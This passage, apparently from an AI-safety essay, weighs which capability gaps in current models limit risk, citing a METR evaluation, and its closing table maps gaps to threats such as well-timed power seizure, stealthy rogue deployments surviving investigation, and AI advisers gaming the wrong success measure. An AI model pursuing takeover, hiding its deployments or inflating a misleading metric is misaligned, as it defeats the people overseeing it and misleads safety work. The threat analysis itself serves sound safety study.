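Developers hope that AI will help them make later systems safe, but a gap in judgement makes it worse at this job. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

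Safety research depends on those choices. Researchers can test whether a program works, but they have no test for whether a model's good behaviour is sincere or whether an alarming incident was a one-off. An AI adviser that picks the wrong measure may then skilfully raise the score on it, and the result will look like progress. Anthropic's first reading of its own incidents shows how easily people make this kind of mistake on their own.

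The gap could also cause safety work to fall behind model building. Suppose a company needs a year to build a new model and, in parallel, a year to work out whether such a model would be safe. If AI cuts the building to four months but the safety work only to ten, the model will be ready six months before anyone knows whether to use it. Competitors will make it hard to leave a finished model unused for that long.

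This imbalance may be smaller than the example suggests. Building better AI also takes judgement, especially about which experiments to run, so the same gap slows that work too. Much safety work is also easy to check, such as finding security holes or testing whether a monitor catches known misbehaviour. The shortage is worst for questions about hidden motives and unfamiliar situations, where people have no correct answers to give the model.

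### What each gap prevents

The gaps differ greatly in how much protection they give and how long they are likely to last. Nobody has measured how fast most of them are closing, so the last column contains rough judgements.

| Missing ability | What its absence prevents | What it leaves possible | How fast it may be filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability over long tasks | Plans with hundreds of steps in which one mistake is fatal | Short attacks, and repeated attempts where failure costs little | Within months on tasks that a computer can check; more slowly on messy work |
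| Judging one's own chances | Well-timed attempts to seize power | Reckless attempts, some of which may serve as warnings | Quickly for familiar tasks with a record of results; perhaps never from experience for a takeover, which offers no practice |
| Stealth | Large hidden deployments that survive an investigation | Small deployments, and damage done before anyone responds | Possibly within months: in spring 2026, METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially |
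| Modelling opponents | Outmanoeuvring alert people who change their plans | Hacking, fraud against careless victims, and attacks directed by a person | Quickly in games with a clear winner; uncertain against people, because feedback is slow and scarce |
| Open-ended judgement | Running a company or research programme well without people | Fast progress on checkable work, bad safety advice, and gradual loss of human influence if people delegate anyway | Probably over years, though recent progress has repeatedly beaten forecasts |
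| Resistance to tricks designed for that system | Dependable victory over an opponent that can study a copy of it | Victory over everyone who has not found the trick | Slowly, if Go is a guide: three kinds of repair failed against new attackers |
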